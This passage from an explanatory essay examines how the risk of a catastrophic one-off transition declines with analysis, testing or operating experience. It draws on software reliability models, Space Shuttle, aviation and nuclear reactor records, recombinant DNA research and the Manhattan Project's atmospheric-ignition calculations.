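Software engineers model the discovery of bugs with exponential and S-shaped curves. The model that Goel and Okumoto developed in the 1970s assumes that all bugs are equally easy to find. If a program contains *a* bugs and testers find each one at a rate *b* per week, the expected number found after *t* weeks is *a*(1 − e^(−*bt*)). The number of bugs left and the rate of new discoveries both decline exponentially. Yamada, Ohba and Osaki (1983), in *S-Shaped Reliability Growth Modeling for Software Error Detection*, modeled data in which the count of detected errors rose slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Their curve fitted those data better than other models. In the curve's usual form, the discovery rate is *ab*²*t*e^(−*bt*), which starts at zero and peaks after 1/*b* weeks.

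In 1980 Okumoto and Goel used a growth model to work out when a company should stop testing a program and release it, a small version of the choice between crossing and waiting. If testing costs c₃ a week, and fixing a bug costs c₁ before release and a larger amount, c₂, afterwards, the expected total cost is lowest when the number of new bugs found each week has dropped to

c₃/(c₂ − c₁).

Until then, another week of testing saves more on later repairs than it costs. The weekly cost corresponds to the background hazard in Binder's condition, and the savings on later repairs correspond to the falling transition risk. *Nonhomogeneous Software Error Detection Rate Model* (Yamada, Narihisa and Ohtera, 1986) cites this rule and analyzes a real failure record. *Optimal Release Problems Based on Software Reliability Growth Models* (Yamada and Osaki, 1989) studies release decisions under several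 growth curves.

If a program has 100 bugs and b is 0.1, testers begin by finding ten bugs a week. If testing costs $20,000 a week and each bug fixed before release saves $10,000, the company should release the program when testers are finding two bugs a week. This happens after 16 weeks, with about 20 bugs left. If each early fix saved a hundred times as much, the company should test for 62 weeks and release with an expected 0.2 bugs. Testing time increases less than fourfold because, in this model, the last bug is no harder to find than the first.

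On the S-shaped curve with the original numbers, a manager who applied the rule on the first day would see no bugs and release the program with all 100 still in it. Testing until the discovery rate has risen and then fallen to two a week, around week 25, would save the company about $210,000.

### Why large systems improve slowly

Real bugs differ enormously in how often they cause failures, and this variation is enough to make their separate exponential declines add up to a power law. In *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, Brady, Anderson and Ball consider a bug that causes a failure in a fraction E of random tests. Its chance of remaining undetected after t tests is e^(−Et), so its expected contribution to the failure rate is E × e^(−Et). Testers have almost certainly found and fixed bugs with E far above 1/t, while those with E far below 1/t remain but rarely cause failures,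 so most failures after t tests come from bugs with E near 1/t.

For example, a program might have five bugs that cause failures in one test in 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, respectively. Its expected failure rate is 4.7 percent after 10 tests, 0.47 percent after 100 and 0.047 percent after 1,000, so ten times as much testing cuts the rate to a tenth. If the program had only the most frequent bug, the rate would drop from 3.7 percent after 10 tests to about 0.0005 percent after 100.

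In general, the failure rate falls as k/t, for some constant k, when each tenfold range of E contains roughly the same number of bugs. Brady and colleagues cite measurements of commercial software that come close to this distribution over several orders of magnitude. They also cite a review of IBM's mainframe operating systems that found the k/t decline. They apply similar mathematics to evolution. In one experiment, the gap between the average fitness of *E. coli* and its limit shrank roughly as 1/t over 10,000 generations, as natural selection removed the most harmful defects first. In systems with only a few defects, the failure rate can still fall exponentially.

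A program's failure rate can also fall more slowly than 1/t. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) tabulate the testing of a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 units. This gives an exponent of about 0.53, inside Duane's usual range. They explain the slowdown in the same way, by large faults showing up before small ones. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in some 5,000 years of running. They also warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, which most growth models leave out.

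The same scarcity of failures makes a low failure rate hard to prove. Littlewood and Strigini consider the best result a test can give, which is no failures at all. For an observer with no other information, the probability that a program will run for a further time t after t₀ hours without failure is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of a failure within the next 1,000. Critical aircraft systems must often have no more than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. This observer would have to see a billion hours without a failure before having even odds of another billion, and a single machine would take about 114,000 years to run that long.

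Other knowledge can make up for limited testing only if it is already very strong. If an observer tests a system for a thousand hours and wants to conclude that its median time to failure is a million hours, they essentially have to believe that before the test begins. A good development method's track record adds only limited evidence. If a method has succeeded in all n earlier projects, the same kind of calculation gives its next project a success probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2), so ten successes out of ten leave a one in twelve chance of failure. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that no existing method could validate such extreme reliability in systems that rely on complex software.

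### The Space Shuttle's risk history

The Space Shuttle offers a rare record of how the risk of catastrophe itself changed. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) applied NASA's risk model of the vehicle, which by then drew on 30 years of flights, to earlier flights. It put the chance of losing the crew and vehicle at 1 in 12 on the first flight, in 1981, and 1 in 10 on the 25th, in 1986, when Challenger broke apart. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, a set of slides by a NASA analyst (Boyer, 2017), put the risk at 1 in 17 after the redesign that followed and 1 in 90 by the end of the program, with an uncertainty range of 1 in 63 to 1 in 127 for the last figure.

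The risk fell in steps, and sometimes it rose. Hamlin found no appreciable improvement in the first 25 flights and large gains only after events such as the two fatal accidents had revealed the main dangers. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett trace one increase of about 80 percent to a change in how NASA applied foam to the external fuel tank after an order to stop using Freon (*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*). More debris then struck the orbiter during launch. Changes after the loss of Columbia in 2003 cut the risk by about 35 percent.

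These estimates come from a model and could be somewhat high. If the risk was 1 in 10 per flight, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was only 8 percent, so either NASA was lucky before Challenger or the true risk was lower. Either way, the risk was certainly far higher than managers believed. They had put it at 1 in 100,000, according to a *Florida Today* report quoted in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011). In the same report, the shuttle program manager, John Shannon, said there had been "no way to know at the time."

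Shannon's defense is only partly right. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that a detailed analysis just before Challenger's last flight would have put the risk at roughly 1 in 50, about a fifth of the true risk but 2,000 times the managers' figure. Engineers already knew that the booster seals could fail in the cold and that foam could damage the orbiter. NASA underestimated both dangers because earlier flights had succeeded and it had not tested its damage models thoroughly. More preparation could have lowered the risk without an accident, but the experience of 24 flights did not lead NASA to prepare more.

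Other rockets also improved with use. Across 19 launch systems, 28 percent of the first few launches failed, compared with about 7 percent of all launches. Benjamin and colleagues fit exponential curves to the early failures of the Soyuz family, Atlas, Delta and the Shuttle, and found that the risk halved about every 40 flights. They attribute the similar rates to a common policy of fixing each unexpected fault as soon as it appeared. In their fitted curves, the risks that engineers already understood declined much more slowly, halving about every 115 flights for the Shuttle and every 770 for the Soyuz family. So although each part of the risk declines exponentially, the total risk falls by a smaller percentage with each flight once the early surprises are gone.

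### From repeated failures to a single transition

The reason for diminishing returns also applies to a single transition. Researchers tend to find the conspicuous flaws first, whatever method they use, and the remaining flaws are ones that method rarely reveals. Keeping r steady for thirty years would take a regular supply of better methods or rapidly growing effort. A power law is therefore the safer assumption for waits of several decades. The choice matters less for waits of a few years, since the two example curves differ by only about one percentage point after five years.

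The measured rates are much less transferable. They come from programs that continued after repeated failures. The Soyuz family alone had 88 failures in 1,573 launches through 1999. If losing a Shuttle had ended the program, it would have stopped at flight 25 with its risk still at 1 in 10, before nearly all the improvement that Hamlin measured. Okumoto and Goel's rule likewise works because a company can still pay to fix a bug after release, whereas a society that loses everything in a failed transition can't repair the damage later.

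Failures of earlier, less dangerous systems can supply some of the missing experience. Thor, an American rocket, failed in five of its first ten launches. Engineers replaced its unreliable parts when they developed Delta from it, and Benjamin and colleagues judge that most of Thor's hidden faults were gone by Delta's first flight. Earlier failures help to the extent that the new system resembles the old one and operates in similar conditions. Brady and colleagues observe that when one team has tested a program until failures become rare, a different tester often finds important bugs quickly, because the first team's tests never reached them. A transition that uses a system in ways its predecessors were never used could likewise expose hidden flaws, even if failures had become rare beforehand.

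Engineers can also improve a design by analyzing it before any physical test. The National Academies' *Reliability Growth* (2015) describes this as a broader kind of reliability growth, useful for systems such as satellites that are poorly suited to operational testing. Most preparation for a one-off catastrophe would have to rely on this kind of analysis. Duane's plots and the software models are based on failures that have already occurred, so they provide little evidence about how quickly analysis alone reduces risk.

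## Is safety prepared in advance or learned by operating the technology?

Before a one-off transition, people would have to make a system safe without seeing it fail. On one account of safety, designers can do this by listing the ways the system could fail, testing its parts, adding backups and calculating the remaining risk. On the rival account, people make a technology safe mainly by using it, because accidents and near misses expose faults that nobody had thought of, which designers then fix.

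If safety comes from analysis, the risk p(t) falls while a society waits. If it comes from operating the technology, p(t) stays flat, because no one uses the technology during the wait. In that case, with a starting risk of 20 percent and a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, waiting thirty years would lower the overall chance of a good outcome from 80 to 77.6 percent, so the society should make the transition at once.

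For most technologies, analysis can probably find some of the risk in advance, and the rest shows up only in use. Suppose analysis can reach the causes of half of the 20 percent risk and removes a tenth of what remains of that half each year, while the other half shows up only in use. The best date to cross moves only from year 30, in the base case where analysis can reach everything, to about year 24. But the society then crosses at a risk of 10.9 percent, and its overall chance of failure rises from 4 to 13 percent. The chance of failure therefore depends heavily on how much of the risk can be found by analysis.

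### Commercial aviation

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated a passenger's chance of dying each time they board a commercial flight, counting accidents and deliberate attacks. The yearly declines below follow from their results, as reported in MIT News' *Study*.

| Period | Risk of death per boarding | Average yearly decline since the previous period |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 | |
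| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 | 7% |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million | 5% |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million | 7% |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million | 10% |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million | 7% |

The risk fell 39-fold, with no sign of the slowdown that a power law would produce. Part of the reason is that airlines carried more than ten times as many passengers in 2019 as in 1970, so they gained more experience each year. But this growth can't explain the whole improvement. If the risk had fallen with total flying at an exponent of 0.4, in the middle of Duane's usual range, a 39-fold improvement would have taken almost 10,000 times as much flying. Airlines must have learned more from each accident than Duane's engineers did, or flying must have become safer for other reasons.

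More recent figures suggest slower but continuing progress. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), puts the rate of fatal accidents at one per 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, compared with one per 3.5 million in 2012–2016, a decline of about 5 percent a year. Single years are too noisy to show a trend. In 2025, 394 people died on board, twice the five-year average, and two crashes caused more than three quarters of those deaths.

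Barnett suggests several causes, including collision avoidance systems, extensive training and the work of government safety agencies, but his paper measured the decline and did not test explanations for it. At least one of these causes came from an accident. The US Congress required collision avoidance systems on airliners after two aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, in 1986.

Advance analysis also appears to work well in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve each new design before it carries passengers. Because no test of a whole system can demonstrate the billion-hour standard from the previous section, engineers test the parts and multiply their probabilities of failure. If each of two backups has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1 in 100 million. Their independence is often doubtful, because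 two engines can fail for the same reason or one can explode and damage the other. Yet most airliners have turned out to be about as reliable as the FAA predicted.

Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, argues that the predictions succeed because the FAA does not really depend on the multiplication. New airliners closely resemble old ones, so regulators can look at how earlier designs performed, check that the changes do no harm, and expect similar results. Manufacturers reached that level of safety by investigating crashes, fixing the specific cause and changing little else, so that old lessons still applied. For example, the rectangular windows of the de Havilland Comet, an early jet airliner, caused cracks at their corners. Investigators discovered this only after crashes in the early 1950s, because pressure tests had not revealed it, and airliners have had rounded windows ever since.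 Manufacturers put electronic flight controls and composite materials in airliners only after decades of use in military aircraft, even though both promised large fuel savings.

Downer's test case is Concorde, which broke with the standard design in its speed, wings, alloys and cruising altitude. It made only about 50,000 flights and had one fatal crash, in 2000. At IATA's 2012–2016 fatal accident rate, that many flights would have had a 1.4 percent chance of including a fatal accident. Ordinary airliners were less safe in Concorde's day, so the contrast with its contemporaries is smaller, and one crash is weak evidence. The Boeing 737 MAX is a later and clearer example. A long service record gives little protection against flaws in the parts of a design that have changed. The MAX was a new version of a very familiar aircraft, but its new flight-control software could push the nose down because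 of one faulty sensor. It crashed twice within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

Knowledge of past accidents is also not enough. Barnett and Reig Torra divided countries into three groups by safety record, and air passengers in the worst group had 36.5 times the death risk of those in the best. The risk in the worst group was about 1 in 2.2 million boardings, close to the world average around 2000, even though everyone had access to the lessons learned since then.

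### Nuclear power reactors

Reactor engineers have had to rely much more on advance analysis. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), which traced the chains of failures that could melt a reactor's core. The study estimated the total chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

Rose and Sweeting (2016), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, compared such predictions with the world's accident record up to 2011. They counted four core melts at commercial power plants: a Scottish reactor in 1967, Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, with Fukushima's three damaged reactors counted as one accident. The world's reactors had run for 14,766 reactor-years by then, so the observed rate was one core melt per 3,700 reactor-years, with a 95 percent range from 1 in 1,442 to 1 in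 13,548.

At WASH-1400's rate, the expected number of core melts in that time is 0.74, and the chance of four or more is about 0.7 percent. However, WASH-1400 analyzed American reactors, and the Scottish and Soviet designs were very different. The United States had one core melt in about 3,730 reactor-years. At WASH-1400's rate, the expected number is 0.19 and the chance of at least one is 17 percent, so the American record alone does not refute the study. Later predictions varied widely. Average estimates in a 1990 NRC study of five plants and an earlier German study ranged from 1 in 250,000 to about 1 in 2,900 a year, and the highest was slightly above the actual worldwide rate.

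Manufacturers of newer reactors have calculated much lower risks, such as 1 in 1.4 million a year for the French EPR and 1 in 2 million for Westinghouse's AP1000. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, counts each damaged reactor separately, which gives eight in 15,247 reactor-years. He finds this record practically impossible to reconcile with such low predictions, even if safety standards improved exponentially. This is good evidence against the method in general, but weaker evidence about the new designs, since none of the eight reactors was one of them.

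The calculations go wrong by assuming that failures are independent, and more calculation does not easily fix this. In 1966 General Electric claimed that the yearly chance of catastrophe was one in a million, because each of three major subsystems would fail only once in a hundred years. Raju applies the same reasoning to Fukushima, which had 13 backup diesel generators. If each had a one in ten chance of failing in a given year, and they failed independently, the chance of losing exactly twelve would be about 1 in 100 billion, but the tsunami disabled twelve at once. The NRC had already stated in 1978 that it did not regard WASH-1400's overall risk figures as reliable.

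Reactor operators have also learned less from experience than airlines, as far as anyone can measure. Since four core melts are too few to show a trend, Rose and Sweeting looked at smaller accidents as well. They modeled the yearly accident rate per reactor as

α e^(−βN),

where α is the initial rate, N is the total number of reactor-years so far and β is the rate of learning. If β is zero, operators have learned nothing. A list of 16 accidents from *The Guardian* gave a β too close to zero to distinguish from it. But 16 accidents cannot settle much, and the 95 percent range for β covers anything from a sixfold improvement to a fourfold deterioration over the whole period.

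A longer list of 99 events, compiled by the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool, did show learning. The accident rate fell by about 2 percent a year, from 1 percent per reactor-year in 1963 to 0.4 percent in 2010, while total experience grew more than 150-fold. The decline, expressed as a power law in experience, has an exponent of about 0.18, just below Duane's usual range.

Both lists are probably missing many accidents. Core melts make up a quarter of the events on the *Guardian* list, an implausibly high share given that American plants alone sent the NRC more than 6,600 reports of operating problems between 1990 and 1992. If reporting improved over time, the true accident rate fell faster than the lists suggest. The International Atomic Energy Agency receives accident reports from its member states but keeps them public for only 12 months. Rose and Sweeting say in *How safe is nuclear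 power?* that a better estimate would require more openness from the agency.

Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* takes a more favorable view of the record, arguing that most core melts happened early, many of them at research reactors, and that technology, operation and regulation have improved greatly since. Rose and Sweeting's count already excludes research reactors, but it still gives the argument some support. Three of their four core melts happened by 1986, in roughly the first quarter of all reactor-years. If the risk had been constant, the chance of at least three falling in that period would have been about 6 percent. This comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the dividing line falls just after an accident. Counting Fukushima as three reactors would also make the numbers equal, with three melts before the line and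 three after. Reactors have most likely become safer, but nobody can determine how quickly.

Downer attributes the slower learning to the small number and variety of reactors. About 400 were operating in 2011. They were of several basic types and generations, and builders adapt each plant to its site. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, experts repeatedly said that the designs of the reactors involved had little bearing on the safety of other plants. If they were right, operators of other plants could also learn relatively little from the accidents.

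### Do organizations learn from failure?

Learning from operation could mean learning from failures or from practice. The difference matters in a one-off transition, because a society could practice safely with a smaller system but could not risk a catastrophic failure. An often-cited study of rocket launches by Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai suggests that organizations learn more from failures. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, they examined more than 4,600 launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, of which 426 failed. Organizations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later. After a year, they retained 89 percent of what they had learned from failures, compared with 34 percent of what they had learned from successes.

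The statistical method behind such findings can indicate learning where none occurred. In *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, Bennett and Snyder (2017) simulated one series of 1,000 attempts, each with the same 1 percent chance of failure, so that no learning could occur. They then ran the standard regression, which predicts each outcome from the numbers of past successes and past failures. Each past failure appeared to lower the chance of another by about 3 percentage points, a statistically significant result.

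The error comes from how the counts are built. Between one failure and the next, the number of past failures stays the same while the number of past successes rises. Among attempts with the same number of past failures, the one that fails therefore has the most past successes. This makes past successes look harmful in the regression, which then makes past failures look helpful to fit the overall failure rate. Bennett and Snyder list Madsen and Desai's paper among those that use this method. They did not reanalyze its data, so the launch result may still be true, but the paper is no longer good evidence for it. The retention figures come from an extension of the same model and are just as doubtful.

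Bennett and Snyder used a method that avoids the problem and found no direct evidence of learning from failure in liver transplants. In some versions of the analysis, one failed operation made another more likely. Field research also suggests that such learning is uncommon. Bennett and Snyder quote Amy Edmondson, who asked executives how many failures in their organizations deserved blame. They usually said 2 to 5 percent, but that 70 to 90 percent were treated as blameworthy, so many failures go unreported. The paper won the *Strategy Science Best Paper Award 2026*, whose committee concluded that such qualitative studies are more informative than the flawed regressions.

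None of this casts doubt on the decline in rocket failures described in the previous section, because that decline appears in a simple count of failures by flight number. Organizations do improve with experience, but researchers have not established that organizations need failures to improve, or that they reliably learn from the failures they have.

### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA research, which joins genes from different organisms, is the best-known case of scientists stopping to prepare before any accident. By 1973 researchers could insert foreign genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Some planned to insert genes from viruses that cause tumors in animals. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, new antibiotic resistance, or DNA from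 animal viruses.

Scientists observed this voluntary moratorium until February 1975, when about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the estimated danger of each experiment, and to keep postponing the most dangerous kinds. The US National Institutes of Health turned this agreement into guidelines in 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed facilities, and called for biological containment, the use of weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory.

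Researchers also tested the danger directly by putting the genes of polyoma, a mouse virus, into *E. coli* and giving the bacteria to mice in a maximum-containment laboratory. The results, published in 1979, showed that the bacteria infected few or no animals and were far less infectious than the virus. Other studies indicated that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not easily become a dangerous germ. The National Institutes of Health relaxed the rules in stages from 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only basic precautions or were exempt.

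Preparation probably did little to lower the danger of a typical experiment, because that danger was low from the start. Scientists went on to do far more experiments under much looser rules, and no epidemic has been traced to the kinds of bacteria that the 1974 letter warned about. If the rules had stayed strict, an absence of accidents would not have shown that the danger was low, because the rules might have prevented accidents.

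Finding out that a risk is low can still be valuable if someone would act differently on the opposite result. Suppose a new technique has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous and is otherwise harmless. If it is dangerous, using it has a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, so the risk of using it now is 5 percent. If a safe test can show whether the technique is dangerous, and scientists give it up when it is, the test removes the entire risk without making the technique any safer. If they would go ahead whatever the result, the risk remains 5 percent on average. The Asilomar scientists had shown that they would hold back, so their tests had this kind of value.

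The episode therefore shows that a short pause can resolve uncertainty with little loss, but it provides almost no evidence about how fast p(t) falls when the danger is real. The tests also involved operating the technology, since researchers made the suspect bacteria and gave them to animals. They could do this safely because testing a small culture in a sealed room addressed nearly the same biological question as a release outside it would have.

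### What the records leave out

Long safety records exist only for technologies that people kept using. Hydrogen passenger airships have no fifty-year safety record because the *Hindenburg* disaster of 1937 ended the business. The surviving records overrepresent technologies whose early accidents were tolerable or whose designers improved them quickly, so typical rates of learning are probably lower than these records suggest. Records of organizations have the same bias, because a rocket company that closes after its first failure has no later launches that could show it failed to learn.

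These records also measure risk per use, and use tends to grow as a technology becomes safer. Sovacool's data imply fewer than one reactor accident a year worldwide in 1963 and nearly two a year in 2010, even though each reactor had become 2.5 times safer. For a technology where one failure could be irrecoverable, the total number of failures matters more than the rate per use. At the observed rate of core melts, a world that could not survive one would have had less than a 2 percent chance of reaching the end of 2011. At the current rate of fatal plane crashes, a world that could not survive one would have about one chance in a thousand of getting through a year of flying.

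There is no record of a technology whose first failure killed everyone, because nobody would be left to write it. The closest substitutes are risk estimates based on a handful of severe accidents, and these are unstable. In *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012) found that the Fukushima accident alone raised their estimate of the risk of a core melt in the following year tenfold. They considered it wrong to assume, as is usual, that accidents are independent of one another, so they used a model that treats them as dependent.

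### When smaller failures can stand in for the final one

Defenders of learning by doing can reply that most disasters have milder counterparts, so people can learn without waiting for the worst failure. *Learning From Failed Attempts* (Morgan) reports that Madsen himself recommends learning from smaller and cheaper mistakes. The NRC has done this since 1979 through its Accident Sequence Precursor Program, which *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) describes as a pioneer in the field. Analysts take an event such as a failed pump and estimate the chance that it could have led to core damage. If a fleet of reactors has one event a year with a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to core damage, such events contribute about one core-damage accident per thousand years, and engineers can estimate that risk before an accident happens.

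Learning from small failures helps prevent a large one only when they share a cause. Operators at Fukushima could have learned about worn parts and bad fuel from failures of single generators, but not what a flood would do to twelve generators at once. In *Comprehensive empirical assessment of nuclear power*, Ayoub and Sornette (2022) studied precursors statistically and attributed 95 percent of the risk at nuclear plants to factors that originate outside the system. They estimate that new designs focused on these factors could reduce Fukushima-scale accidents to about one in 300 years for the worldwide fleet. Analysts can therefore use precursors to identify the main source of danger, but only if they look beyond the equipment that fails most often.

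Someone also has to treat the small failure as a warning. Foam broke off the Space Shuttle *Atlantis* during a launch in 2002, but NASA investigated only briefly because the mission succeeded. After the same problem destroyed *Columbia* in 2003, investigators reviewed 30,000 documents, interviewed more than 200 people and recommended 29 changes. Even accidents do not always get this much attention. IATA found that countries completed only 63 percent of the reports they owed on air accidents between 2019 and 2023, and 19 percent in Africa.

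Finally, the smaller version's failures have to be contained, and they have to resemble those of the full system. Bacteria in a sealed laboratory met both conditions fairly well. A technology that becomes dangerous only above a certain scale or ability would not meet the second, because every trial below that level could go well without revealing the danger above it.

Where the conditions hold, precursors can be worth a considerable risk. In the mixed example at the start of this section, analysis could not detect half of the 20 percent risk. If trials of a smaller system let engineers find and remove four fifths of that half, the best overall chance of success would rise from 87 to about 95 percent. The trials would be worth running unless they had more than about an 8 percent chance of causing the catastrophe themselves.

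## Can preparation bring the risk close to zero, or is there a floor?

In the mixed example of the previous section, analysis could not reach half of the 20 percent risk, so waiting alone could never bring the risk below 10 percent. A risk-reduction curve of this kind has a floor, f. If preparation removes a constant fraction of the risk above the floor each year, the curve is

p(t) = f + (p₀ − f)e^(−rt),

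where p₀ is the risk today. The rate r now applies only to the part of the risk above the floor.

### The best date with a floor

The slope of this curve is −r(p − f), so Binder's condition for waiting becomes r(p − f)/(1 − p) > h. The two sides are equal at the best crossing risk,

p* = (h + rf)/(h + r),

which the society reaches after (1/r) × ln[(p₀ − f)/(p* − f)] years. Without a floor, p* is h/(h + r), as before. The table adds floors of different heights to the base case, where the risk starts at 20 percent, r is 0.1 and h is 0.001.

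| Floor | Best wait | Risk at crossing | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 30 years | 1.0% | 96.1% |
| 2% | 29 years | 3.0% | 94.2% |
| 5% | 28 years | 5.9% | 91.5% |
| 10% | 24 years | 10.9% | 87.0% |
| 15% | 18 years | 15.8% | 82.7% |
| 19% | 2 years | 19.8% | 80.0% |

A floor of 10 percent shortens the best wait because preparation has less risk to remove. In year ten, the risk of crossing falls by about 0.7 percentage points a year without a floor and by half as much with one, while the danger of waiting is the same in both cases. If the floor is above about 19.2 percent, the society should cross at once. With a constant hazard, the society should still cross even if the floor is very high, but under other assumptions a very high floor can justify never crossing.

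The best wait gets slightly longer if the floor adds to the removable risk instead of replacing part of it. If the society discovers 10 percentage points of irreducible risk on top of the 20 points of removable risk it already knew about, the best wait increases from 30 to 31 years. The transition is less likely to succeed, so the society loses a little less if another disaster strikes first.

As with the power-law curve, keeping to a planned date is safer than waiting for a target risk. If a society overlooks a 10 percent floor and still crosses in year 30, its overall chance of success is only 0.1 percentage points below the best available. But if it waits for the risk to fall to 1 percent, it will wait forever, and after about 118 years its overall chance of success will be lower than if it had crossed on the first day.

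Lowering the floor also helps more than speeding up the work. With a floor of 10 percent, doubling r raises the best overall chance of success from 87.0 to 88.2 percent, while halving the floor raises it to 91.5 percent.

### True floors and epistemic floors

A floor may be a fact about the technology or a limit on what people can know about it. A true floor is risk that no preparation can remove, such as a fault that appears only in full-scale use. An epistemic floor is risk that more analysis of the same kind cannot rule out, so the real danger may be zero but the people deciding cannot be sure.

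Both kinds of floor raise p(t), since p(t) is a judgment based on the available evidence. They have different effects when a society repeats the transition. If each of ten transitions carries a true risk of 1 percent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 9.6 percent. If instead there is a 1 percent chance that the safety argument is wrong and every such transition is fatal, the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent no matter how many times the society repeats it. An epistemic floor can also fall when researchers find a new kind of evidence.

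Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain where epistemic floors come from. When experts calculate the probability of a catastrophe, they are really giving its probability on the assumption that their argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The first term is the risk if the argument is sound, and the second is the risk if it is flawed, each weighted by the probability of that case.

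Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, which brings the total to just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the experts refined their calculation until it gave one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in a million. More work within the same argument does not lower this floor unless it also makes a flaw less likely.

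Ord and his colleagues apply this mainly to very small risks, because a tiny error term hardly changes a calculated risk of 10 percent. But the error term can be large for a poorly understood technology. In the base case, suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the whole approach to safety is mistaken and that preparation achieves nothing. The curve is then

p(t) = 0.9 × 20% × e^(−rt) + 0.1 × 20%,

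which has a floor of 2 percent. In year 30 the calculated risk is 1 percent, but the risk after allowing for error is 2.9 percent. The best date is only about a year earlier than without the error term.

### How often careful arguments fail

Retractions give a rough lower limit on the rate of serious flaws in scientific papers. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of biomedical papers, of which journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000. The analysts estimated that the retraction rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher, and it may differ between fields.

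An argument can fail in its theory, in its model of the particular case, or in its calculations. The physicist Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was inadequate because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft to a calculation error in which one piece of software used imperial units where another required metric ones. People get even simple arithmetic wrong when lives depend on it, and hospital studies suggest that staff give the wrong dose about 1 to 2 percent of the times they give a drug.

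Longer arguments are more likely to contain an error. If an argument has 30 steps and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3 percent. That is far larger than the risks of one in a million or less that people often use such arguments to establish.

### Igniting the atmosphere

The first global catastrophe that scientists tried to rule out by calculation was a nuclear fire in the atmosphere. Physicists working on the atomic bomb in the 1940s asked whether its explosion might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. If this fusion released enough energy to heat the surrounding air to the same temperature, the reaction could spread around the world.

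Emil Konopinski and two colleagues at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, wrote up the calculations in 1946, a year after the first bomb test. They compared the energy that fusion would add to very hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. Hot electrons radiate strongly, and air is so transparent that most of this radiation escapes. They concluded that the losses exceed the gains at every temperature, in a passage quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

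The safety factor, the ratio of losses to gains, shrank as the air got hotter, falling to about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees. At that temperature, underestimating the fusion energy by more than 60 percent would have reversed the result. But the physicists had deliberately exaggerated the danger, for example by assuming that nitrogen nuclei react very readily. They also found that only bombs far larger than any then planned could heat enough air to that temperature, and that even then, collisions between radiation and electrons would drain away more energy.

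Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds these arguments convincing but notes that the physicists left open a remote possibility that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way. They recommended further work because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

They gave no probability of catastrophe, but in 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported one from an interview with Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project. She wrote that Compton had decided to stop the tests if the chance of global catastrophe proved greater than three in a million, and that the calculations had put it slightly lower. Kent could not see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure. In 2000 he asked Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos. Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made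 the number up and that it was "far, far too large".

*Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project* reproduces an interview in which Bethe also said he had been completely certain at the first test. The essay notes that Ord and others have called the test reckless because the calculations could have contained an error. As far as anyone can tell, Bethe was right about the physics, but his certainty is harder to defend, because he and his colleagues could have missed an error.

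### Castle Bravo

Eight years after the 1946 report, Los Alamos scientists made an error of this kind about another nuclear explosion. In the Castle Bravo test on March 1, 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* puts the predicted yield at five to six megatons of TNT, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* puts it at six to seven, and Ord and his colleagues cite a range of four to eight. The actual yield was 15 megatons, well above all of these ranges.

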